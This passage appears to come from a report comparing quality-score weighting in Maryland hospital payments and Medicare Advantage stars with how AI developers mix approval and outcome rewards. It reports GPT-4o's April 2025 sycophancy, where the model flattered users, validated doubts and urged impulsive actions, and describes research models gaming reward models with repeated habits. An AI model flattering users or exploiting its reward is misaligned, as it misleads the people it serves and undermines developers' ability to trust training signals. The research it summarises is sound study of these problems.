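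The gap remained nearly a decade later. HSCRC compared 2022 with the year to June 2024 and found that scores on every topic had changed by between −1 and +2 points, both in Maryland and nationally. Staff responsiveness got slightly worse in Maryland and slightly better in the rest of the country. The agency had also begun to count average survey scores in rate year 2024, as the hospital star rating now does, but dropped them for rate year 2028 because it saw no evidence that they had led to improvement.

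Maryland chose a heavy weight for patient experience because its scores were low, so the low ratings are not evidence that the weight lowers ratings. Whether the gap narrowed is more informative, and on these figures it barely did.

One possible explanation is that the payment formula was too generous. When Maryland first set the scale for rate year 2017, almost every hospital was due a reward, and a preliminary calculation put the statewide gain at $30 million. The average hospital scored 24 out of 100 on patient experience, and the best scored 54. HSCRC reset the scale after the fact so that hospitals below the state average paid a penalty. The hospitals objected that the agency had promised a predictable scale.

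That excuse doesn't apply to the later years. In HSCRC's calculations for rate year 2024, 34 hospitals lost a combined total of about $67.5 million and seven gained $3.6 million. Penalties of that size should have got hospital managers' attention. The agency gave the survey scores as one reason for Maryland's low overall results. Perhaps the hospitals didn't know how to raise those scores, or raising them would have cost more than the money at stake. The state and its hospital association set up a group to share methods that had worked, but only about a year before HSCRC wrote its policy for rate year 2028.

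### Clinical results under a light weight

There is little sign that Maryland's hospitals let clinical care slide, even though it made up only 10% or 15% of their score. From July 2011 to June 2014, before the survey weight increased, Maryland's 30-day death rates were lower than the nation's for heart failure (10.9% against 11.6%) and pneumonia (10.6% against 11.5%), and about the same for heart attack. In its latest comparison, HSCRC describes the state as essentially on par with the nation, with deaths slightly less common for five conditions, including those three, and slightly more common for stroke.

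Maryland's infection rates look a little worse than the nation's. In the year to June 2024, they were higher relative to CDC's predictions for five of six infection types, though the state did better than the nation on an index of surgical and other complications. The weights are unlikely to explain the infection results, because Maryland gave safety more weight than CMS did throughout these years. CDC's analysis also found that most of Maryland's year-to-year changes in infections were too small to distinguish from chance.

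The state's main clinical measure had a more serious problem. It counted deaths in the hospital but left out any patient with a billing code for palliative care, which CMS's national death rates do not do. Between 2013 and 2015 the share of deaths with that code rose from 43% to 61%. The effect shows up in a simple calculation from HSCRC's counts:

| Deaths per 100 discharges | 2013 | 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
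| All patients | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| Patients without a palliative care code | 1.15 | 0.78 |

Among all patients the death rate hardly moved. Among the patients who could count, it fell by a third. (The official measure also adjusts for risk and covers only the diagnoses that account for most deaths. It fell by a quarter, from 2.87% to 2.15%.)

Palliative care may actually have been spreading, since the code also became more common among patients who survived. But hospitals got credit for the drop either way. HSCRC ended the exclusion for rate year 2019. The low weight on clinical care limited what a hospital could earn from the code, though this effect seems to have been unintended.

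### The study of global budgets

The best comparison of Maryland with other states examines a different policy, the global budget. Since 2014, HSCRC has fixed each hospital's total revenue for the year in advance, so a hospital that treats fewer patients keeps the savings. In *Patient experience with hospital care following the Maryland global budget revenue model*, Shammas, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether this changed patients' ratings. They expected ratings to improve because ratings affect the size of the budget.

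They compared 43 Maryland hospitals with 801 in other states from 2010 to 2016. They kept only states that, like Maryland, had expanded Medicaid by 2014 and had not passed a particular law on involving family caregivers before 2016, because earlier research suggested that the law itself raised ratings. The estimates are in percentage points, relative to the other states:

| Survey item | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
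| --- | --- | --- |
| Would definitely recommend the hospital | −1.19 | −1.97 to −0.41 |
| Overall rating of 9 or 10 | −0.93 | −1.71 to −0.15 |
| Room always clean | +1.10 | +0.20 to +2.00 |

The other seven items, including communication with nurses and doctors, showed no clear change.

These effects are small, and the evidence for them is not strong. Before Shammas and colleagues adjusted for county characteristics such as poverty and the number of nurses, none of the ten items showed a clear change, and the intervals for recommendation and overall rating were more than twice as wide. All 43 hospitals are in Maryland, so anything else that happened there after 2014, such as worsening emergency department crowding, would look like an effect of the budgets.

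The study also can't isolate the survey weight, for several reasons:

- The weight reached 45% only for rate year 2017 and 50% for 2018, so the heavier weights covered at most part of the period after 2014.
- Most hospitals in the other states were presumably in the national program, where the survey had 25% or 30%. The comparison is between two weights and not between a weight and none.
- The budgets may have affected ratings directly. If they lowered top ratings by 2 points and the heavier weight raised them by 1, the study would find a fall of 1, which is about what it did find.

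A fixed budget could plausibly lower ratings by giving a hospital reason to economize on staff and to move routine operations out of its wards. Moving those operations would leave fewer surgical patients on the wards, and they give the highest ratings. In Maryland, about 75% of surgical patients gave a 9 or 10 between 2021 and 2024, compared with 65% of medical patients. CMS adjusts survey scores for the type of ward, but that adjustment can't distinguish routine operations from complicated ones.

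If its estimates are about right, the study rules out a large net gain. Any improvement from the survey incentive in those years wasn't enough to make Maryland's ratings rise faster than those in other states.

### Why Maryland cut the weight

HSCRC cut the weight to 38% to make its program more like the national one before Maryland's hospitals move to CMS's quality programs for traditional Medicare patients in rate year 2029 or 2030. The move is part of AHEAD, a new federal payment model that Maryland joined in January 2026. The cut had little to do with whether the old weight had worked.

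The Maryland Hospital Association wanted to go further, and asked for three equal domains with the emergency wait and follow-up measures removed from the score. Under the weights that MHA (2025) proposed, the patient experience domain would fall to 33.3%, but all of it would come from the survey, compared with the 25% the survey ended up with. Hospitals seem to have preferred being graded on the survey to being graded on emergency waits. They trail the nation on both, but the national program doesn't count emergency waits.

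HSCRC kept the waiting-time measure because patients and the state legislature were complaining about waits. A median waiting time is also harder to improve by coaching than a survey answer. Waits for admitted patients fell more in the first eight months of 2025 than they had in 2024, although some of the hospitals with the longest waits improved little or got worse.

HSCRC analyzed why its program and the national one would pay the same Maryland hospitals such different amounts in 2026. More than 60% of the difference came from how each program converts a score into dollars, and domain weights were the second-largest factor.

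The cut won't provide a clean test either. Rate year 2028 is based mostly on care in 2026, so the lower survey weight and the new federal model started in the same month.

### Medicare Advantage: from 1.5 to 4 and back to 2

In Medicare Advantage, CMS rates insurers by contract, and one contract can cover many plans and several states. Each contract gets one to five stars on up to about 40 measures. Some measures come from a survey in which members report on their care, their doctors and the plan itself. Others are clinical, such as the share of members with controlled blood pressure, or come from administrative records, such as complaints and appeals. To get the overall rating, CMS takes a weighted average of the stars, adds a small reward for consistently good results, and rounds to the nearest half star.

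Reaching four stars is worth a lot of money to an insurer. Suppose Medicare's benchmark payment in a county is $1,100 per member per month and an insurer offers to provide the standard benefits for $950. With 3.5 stars, the insurer receives 65% of the $150 difference, or $97.50, to spend on extra benefits or lower premiums. With four stars, the benchmark rises by 5% to $1,155, and the insurer receives 65% of the larger difference, or $133.25. The extra half star is worth $35.75 per member per month, or about $43 million a year for a contract with 100,000 members, and the better benefits this money funds attract more members.

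Medicare Advantage bonuses add to federal spending, unlike the hospital program's bonuses. KFF, a health policy research group, estimated that the Medicare Advantage bonuses would total at least $12.7 billion in 2025.

CMS gives measures of members' experience, complaints and access the same weight. It changed that weight three times in six years:

| Ratings for | Weight per measure | Share of the overall rating |
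| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 32% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 2 | 39% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 4 | 56% |
| 2026 | 2 | 39% |

For comparison, most process measures have a weight of 1 and most outcome measures have a weight of 3. The shares are calculated by applying each weight to the 2024 list of 40 measures, where 14 were in this group and the other 26 had a combined weight of 44. The member survey alone accounted for 32% of the rating at its peak and 22% after the cut, which is the same share that patient experience has in the hospital star rating.

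CMS doubled the weight to 4 in a rule of June 2020, saying it wanted members' views to count for more. Insurers objected that survey answers are subjective. In April 2023, before most of the effects of the heavier weight could be known, CMS decided to return it to 2 from the 2026 ratings. CMS said it wanted to match its other quality programs and its general quality strategy, and to balance members' views against clinical results, but it did not argue that the heavier weight had failed.

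The weight given to patient experience could determine whether a contract earns a bonus. Suppose a contract averages 4.5 stars on experience, complaints and access measures and 3.2 on everything else. If the first group has a weight of 4, the overall average is 3.93, which rounds to four stars and earns the bonus. If the weight is 2, the same performance averages 3.71, which rounds to 3.5 stars and earns no bonus.

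A November 2025 proposal from CMS would shrink the group further. It would drop 12 measures, mostly administrative ones or ones on which nearly all insurers do well. Eight of the 12 are in this group, including complaints, appeals and two survey items. On the 2024 list, that would leave six measures in the group, all from the survey, and they would make up 23% of the rating.

It is hard to tell from the ratings whether the heavier weight improved members' experience. CMS grades the survey measures largely on a curve, so if every insurer improved equally, their stars would stay the same. The weight also changed for every contract at once, just as insurers were recovering from the pandemic. Comparing members' answers with those of people in traditional Medicare, whom CMS also surveys, would be a better test. But people choose which program to join, and those who leave a plan they dislike drop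 out of its survey.

### Contract consolidation

Insurers had found a way to earn bonuses without improving on any measure in the rating. This worked because CMS scored contracts, and insurers could decide which members belonged to each one.

An invented insurer has 400,000 members in Contract North, rated 3.5 stars, and 100,000 in Contract South, rated 4.5 stars. It tells CMS that it is merging North into South. Under the rules in force until 2019, the merged contract kept the surviving contract's rating, so all 500,000 members would be in a 4.5-star contract. At that level the insurer also keeps 70% of the difference between its bid and the benchmark, instead of 65%. With the same $950 bid, each former North member brings in an extra $46 a month, or about $221 million a year in total, and no member has to change doctors.

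The merger also misled people choosing a plan. Shoppers in North's area saw a 4.5-star rating based on members elsewhere, and North's own poor results disappeared from the ratings. Those results would lower the merged contract's rating once CMS had collected surveys and clinical data from all its members, but by then the insurer could merge again into another contract with a better rating.

The practice was legal and widespread. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, warned about it for several years as insurers moved well over a million members from contracts without a bonus to contracts with one, at Medicare's expense.

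No set of weights could have prevented this, because the merged contract's score was a weighted average of South's results and excluded North's. Even if CMS had put all the weight on the survey, or all of it on deaths, the 400,000 members would still have been counted under South's score. A gate would not have helped either, because South would have passed it.

Congress closed most of the gap in the Bipartisan Budget Act of February 2018. For mergers approved from January 2019 onward, CMS has to average the results of the old contracts, weighted by membership. A merged North and South would average 3.7 stars, which rounds to 3.5. The insurer would gain nothing for North's members and lose South's bonus, about $55 million a year.

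Averaging removed the largest profits from merging, but an insurer can still gain if its contracts' average rounds up to four stars. If South had 200,000 members, the average would be 3.83, which rounds to four, and the insurer would earn the bonus on all 600,000 members. It would lose a little on South's members, whose rating falls from 4.5, and gain much more on North's.

In 2020 MedPAC recommended replacing the bonus program with one that scores insurers separately in each local area. Members would count toward the score for the area where they live, so insurers could no longer profit from using mergers to move them into better-rated contracts. Each score would also be based on fewer members, and small contracts already have trouble collecting enough surveys.

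## GPT-4o in April 2025: user ratings added to a mixed reward

CMS publishes the weights in its ratings and announces changes to them well in advance. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also mixes people's approval with other measures when it trains a model, but keeps the weights private. In April 2025 it changed the mix for GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after starting the release.

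### Training on several rewards at once

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a chatbot. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts. OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

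Some signals are outcome rewards, which depend on a checked result, such as a correct answer or a passed test, and others are approval rewards, which depend on people's ratings. Because people can't rate every answer, developers often train a reward model to predict their ratings and use the predictions instead. OpenAI's signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for the model's behavior, and whether users like them. OpenAI says the signals' relative weights shape the result, but not how it combines them. If it adds them up, each answer gets a composite score in which strong user approval can make up for a wrong answer.

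### What the update changed

OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one update. The April update changed the model's use of user feedback, its memory of users and the freshness of its training data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers this signal often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

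OpenAI believes that the changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened its primary reward signal. That signal had been limiting sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The company added that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not say what the primary signal measures.

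In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on April 29, OpenAI wrote that it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, and blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. According to extracts in ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

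### The tests before release

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on the update:

| Check | Result | Limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | High scores | Mostly looked for harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users liked it | Measured the users' own approval |
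| Conversations with expert testers | Some thought it felt slightly off | Did not explicitly flag sycophancy, according to OpenAI |

The user trial was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave some users the new version and compared their behavior with that of other users. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers, and usage. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do well on that test whether or not its answers are better. The study of hospitals' Leapfrog grades and patient ratings had a similar flaw, because Leapfrog used the ratings to calculate the grades.

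The update had good numbers, but testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because the trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

A New York Times investigation describes the same sequence. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Engineers had narrowed many candidates to a few with high scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the Times that users in the A/B test preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to the Khaleej Times reprint, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The Decoder reports that the team responsible for the model's tone then found HH too sycophantic, but management approved it.

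OpenAI and the Times differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers were more concerned about tone and style and that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, while the Times reported that the tone team had identified it. The Times relied on employees' recollections, and OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI gives these dates for 2025:

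- On Thursday, April 24, it began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.
- On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

On Tuesday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that free users had the old version back and paying users should get it later that day, Fortune reported. OpenAI published its longer explanation on May 2.

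OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the faulty version validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The flattery and the rollback were public, but outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to check its explanation that the reward weights were the cause. The rollback can't confirm that explanation, because it removed the new reward signal, the memory changes and the newer data together. A better test would be to train the same update without the user ratings and compare the two versions, but neither of OpenAI's posts reports one. The Decoder notes that the restored March version also had sycophancy problems, so the update probably worsened an existing problem.

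### When training on approval increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means training a model on a reward learned from people's choices between answers. In their idealized version, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

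New probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards, as opposed to keeping the model close to its starting point.

Suppose a user states a false belief. Before training, the model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. When raters compare an agreeing answer with a correction, they choose the agreeing one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A reward model fitted to these choices scores agreeing answers 0.405 higher (the natural logarithm of 1.5). Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 for each unit of β:

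- At β = 1, the model agrees 27% of the time.
- At β = 5, it agrees 65% of the time.

A mild preference among raters has become the model's usual behavior.

Agreement increases on a prompt exactly when e^(β × reward) is higher on average among agreeing answers than among corrections, where β is how strongly training favors high-reward answers. Comparing average rewards is enough when β is small, but the few highest-scoring answers matter most when it is large. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers get 0 and the tenth, an especially warm one, gets 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3. At β = 0.5, agreement falls from 20% to 17%, but at β = 2 it rises to 58%, even though a developer who checked only the average rewards would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

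Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

Penalty = ln(average of e^(β × reward) for agreeing answers ÷ the same average for corrections) ÷ β

If the result is negative, the penalty is zero. In the example with the raters, the penalty is 0.405, which brings agreement back to 20%. In the example with the warm answers, it is 0.86 at β = 2 and zero at β = 0.5. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of keeping agreement from rising, so it should preserve most of what the model learned from human feedback.

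The penalty only prevents an increase, so the model in the example would still agree with one false belief in five. A developer also has to know that the user's belief is false and reliably detect agreement, which can be implicit. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, training may teach the model to exploit them. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy.

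They did test whether reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. For each of several thousand prompts, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. Most of the prompts contained a user's mistaken guess or challenged a previous answer. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

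The instructions used to produce agreeing answers may also have made them more encouraging, so the reward models may have scored them higher partly because of their style. These models were much smaller than those companies may use for their chatbots, so the 30% to 40% figure can't be applied to GPT-4o.

### How a change in weights could have done it

The same formula works when the reward is a weighted sum of several signals. Suppose agreeing answers score 1 on approval and 0 on the primary signal, while corrections score the reverse. With β = 5 and a model that starts by agreeing 20% of the time, the weights decide the result:

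| Weight on primary signal | Weight on approval | Agreement after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 30% | 3% |
| 60% | 40% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |

OpenAI's explanation could be true even if no one decided that accuracy mattered less, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal has 60 points of weight and existing approval signals have 40. A developer adds thumbs ratings with 50 points and rescales the total to 100%. The primary signal falls to 40%, approval rises to 60%, and agreement rises from 8% to 40%.

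Math or coding tests might not detect the change, because few of their questions include a false belief for the model to agree with. Testing the new signal alone might also miss it, because the effect depends on the weights of the other signals in the final mix.

### Do users prefer flattery?

The explanation also assumes that people reward agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this at Meta, which makes a rival chatbot. They used an AI grader to judge how strongly answers in three public datasets validated the user, then compared the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected:

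| Dataset | Preferred answer more validating | Equal | Less validating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters' preference for validating answers is weak and is often strongest when agreement is appropriate, such as when the user has the facts right. This is evidence against the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. But on mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more validating answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less validating one. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less validating answer.

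Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the most like ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, because its voters are users judging answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such people reward agreement more than independent raters would. The Chatbot Arena result fits that idea, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions. Even a weak preference can matter, as the example with 60% of raters shows.

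### What OpenAI changed, and later reports

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block a release over problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts, even when A/B tests looked good. This rule is similar to the gates in hospital ratings, but OpenAI applies it before release, and higher approval can still offset lower accuracy in the reward. The company also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which still measures approval but may be harder to raise with a single flattering answer.

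OpenAI continued to use user feedback in training. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that GPT-4o's popularity had led engineers to keep relying on user signals in later updates, despite earlier warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe. That month, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in an internal memo, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considered users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also let users adjust the chatbot's warmth, so they could choose a friendlier tone without OpenAI making it the default.

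OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. The company says that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites two outside studies that also found improvement. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. Neither result shows whether OpenAI reduced the weight on user ratings, since better tests or other training could have produced the same gains. By October 2026, people alleging harm from GPT-4o had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI.

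## Combining approval and outcome rewards in AI training

OpenAI keeps its reward weights private, but researchers elsewhere have published formulas for combining several rewards and tested them on smaller models. Most of these methods, such as a weighted sum or a gate, have a counterpart in the hospital programs. Unlike people studying hospitals, these researchers can train copies of one model under different rules and compare the results. But few of the experiments pair people's approval with a checked result. Many use two automatic rewards, so they are better tests of the formulas than of combining approval with outcomes.

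### The signals developers use

Developers used to train chatbots mostly on approval rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports that outcome rewards are now the standard because developers can train on them for much longer before the model starts to exploit flaws in the reward.

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. For these, some developers now have a language model grade each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Baldo and colleagues cite reports from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and the team behind Kimi, and argue that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, while human approval can capture qualities that are hard to list. Baldo and colleagues have a stake in this argument because they work at Sword Health, a health company that trains its own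 reward model on psychologists' preferences.

### Weighted sums

The simplest way to combine two rewards is a weighted sum with fixed weights, as in the hospital composites. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tested what happens when a model trains on such a sum for too long. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched what the person in the original conversation had said. The other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged quality by averaging several other automatic measures of vocabulary and variety, in place of human ratings.

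In one study, training on a single reward raised quality at first and then lowered it, even as the reward kept climbing. The researchers call the turning point the proxy point. When they plotted quality against both rewards together, it did not peak at the two proxy points they had found separately. They attribute the shift to correlation between the rewards, since training that raises one also moves the other. A developer therefore can't set a limit for each reward separately and then use those limits when training on both. *The Perfect Blend*, a 2024 paper, similarly argues that no single early stopping point suits all reward models, because each has its own flaws.

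Moskovitz and colleagues replaced the fixed weights with targets:

Stay as close as possible to the starting model, while each reward equals its proxy point.

Training enforces the targets by adjusting each reward's weight as it goes. If the intent reward is 0.45 and its target is 0.50, its weight rises. If the reward overshoots to 0.53, its weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the reward back down.

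This version produced better quality than a weighted sum whose fixed weights the researchers chose from ten trial runs. It also held up better when they trained for three times as long. Targets set 10% too high or too low gave worse results, and targets from the joint plot worked better than those found separately. Another version, which maximized the weighted sum and used the proxy points only as ceilings, did worse.

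The method needs a measure of true quality to find the proxy points, and a developer with such a measure already has much of what the rewards were supposed to provide. For human approval, the developer could occasionally pause training and have independent people rate the answers. Value-based purchasing also has a ceiling, since a hospital earns nothing for exceeding the benchmark, but CMS did not set the benchmark at a point where higher scores stop reflecting better care.

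### Putting rewards on one scale

The difference between nominal and effective weight also matters in training. If approval scores vary much more between answers than pass-or-fail test scores do, approval dominates the total even when the two have equal weights.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, adds rewards together before rescaling them. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and GRPO totals the rewards for each answer. It then subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result is the training signal, which makes an answer more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

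Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, show that dividing after adding erases information. Their example has two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. Their alternative, GDPO, rescales each reward separately and then adds the results:

| Total rewards of the two answers | Signal with GRPO | Signal with GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
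| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

GRPO reinforces an answer that earns both rewards no more strongly than an answer that earns one. GDPO reinforces the first more strongly because it standardizes each reward before weighting it, as CMS does with each group of measures in its hospital star rating.

Even after rescaling, one reward can offset the other. If one answer is correct but disliked and the other is liked but wrong, the two rescaled rewards cancel out and training favors neither. Liu and colleagues give a three-answer example in which the first reward goes to two answers and the second reward to the third. With equal weights, the rescaled rewards cancel in this example too, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would preserve the difference. Rescaling can also exaggerate trivial differences. If approval scores in a group differ by only hundredths of a point, dividing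 by their spread makes those differences count as much as the difference between right and wrong.

GDPO brought modest gains. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to operate software tools, with one reward for the correct action and one for the required format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of answers in the right format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. They also tried GRPO without the division, a variant that DeepSeek used for its V3.2 model. Accuracy was 29.3%, and the model never learned the format. With a model twice the size, GDPO's advantage over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format. Other researchers have since adopted GDPO. For example, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information.

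### Gates

An early gate in chatbot training came from Meta. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict and a single model can struggle to judge both. The rule for combining them was a switch:

- If the prompt is one that Meta marked as a safety risk, or the answer's safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
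- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

An answer that scores 0.90 on helpfulness and 0.14 on safety therefore gets 0.14, but it gets 0.90 if its safety score rises to 0.16. A hospital gate creates the same kind of jump at its threshold. On ordinary prompts, an answer above the threshold also gets no extra reward for being safer. Both reward models learned from human preferences, so this gate uses one kind of approval to limit another.

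Liu and colleagues tested a gate that depends on a checked result, after first trying to set priorities with weights alone. They trained versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on 40,000 competition math problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right. The smallest model reached an almost perfect length score within the first 100 of 500 training steps, while its correctness fell.

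Reducing the weight on length should have fixed this, but with a larger model, cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. Only a cut to 0.25 made a clear difference. The researchers then made the length reward conditional:

Length reward = 1 if the answer is within the limit and correct, and 0 otherwise.

These are the results for the larger model on AIME, a hard American math competition:

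| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the combination of the gate and separate rescaling made the model more accurate than it was before training. The evidence for that gain is thin, because a year's AIME has only 30 problems, and the 4.6 points that the gate added to GDPO equal between one and two problems. On four other sets of problems, the gate changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. The weights also became more reliable with the gate, in that reducing the weight on length now steadily increased the share of long answers.

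The same gate could apply to approval. In the earlier example of a model trained on 40% accuracy and 60% approval, agreement with a user's false belief rose from 20% to 40%. If an answer earns approval points only when it is accurate, the agreeing answer gets 0, the correction gets 0.4, and after the same amount of training the model agrees only 3% of the time. This gate is much stricter than the hospital safety cap, which takes away at most one star.

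A gate based on accuracy works only where someone can check accuracy, and a question such as whether to apologize to a sister has no reference answer. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses vetoes for such questions. The model being trained writes several replies to a person's account of a conflict. A frozen copy of the model lists the other people affected, then judges whether each of them, and the user, would find each reply acceptable. Training favors replies judged acceptable to everyone over replies that anyone would veto. The researchers chose vetoes over averaging because an average would let a majority override one person's serious objection.

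They measured how often a model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, out of the replies that took a clear position:

| Test | Before | After | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User states an intent to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Online readers judged the user to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Both sides of one conflict, told separately, hear that they are not at fault | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |

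These are large reductions, though the model still sided with a third of the users whom readers had judged to be wrong. The vetoes depend on the model's predictions of what other people would accept, so a model that wrongly predicts what the sister would accept will apply the wrong veto. Training also led some models to answer as if they were one of the people in the story, describing hurt feelings as their own, and the researchers needed an extra round of training to stop this.

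### Penalties added during training

Baldo and colleagues took a different approach to tasks without a checkable answer. Their method, Dynalize, keeps a reward model fitted to human preferences as the main signal and subtracts penalties for bad habits as they appear:

Reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalized habits in the answer

The list of penalized habits starts empty. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and looks for habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time. A smaller model then checks every answer against the list. A penalty leaves the list when no answer in a step triggers it.

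They tested this on clinical counseling and creative writing, with 200 training steps for each. The counseling reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists, and the writing one from people's choices between stories. To see whether the answers were really improving, the researchers scored them on outside benchmarks that played no part in training:

| Task and training | Benchmark at its best point | Benchmark at the end | Reward model's score near the end |
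| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone raised the reward model's score throughout, while benchmark scores rose and then fell. With penalties, the reward model's score ended a little lower than without them, and benchmark scores ended higher.

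The habits were often trivial. In counseling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither is wrong in a single answer, and a psychologist comparing two replies would have little reason to object to "Okay". A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect that most other replies begin the same way.

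A hospital's survey score can also miss this kind of repetition, because each patient hears a scripted sentence only a few times even if every nurse uses it.

The researchers tried to improve the reward model by adding about 15,000 training examples to the original 30,000. In each new example, the preferred answer had none of the habits and the rejected one had at least one. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as before (78.6% against 78.5%), and the counseling model learned to exploit it too, mostly through different habits. Training the reward model on whole conversations, so that it could see earlier replies, did not prevent the decline either.

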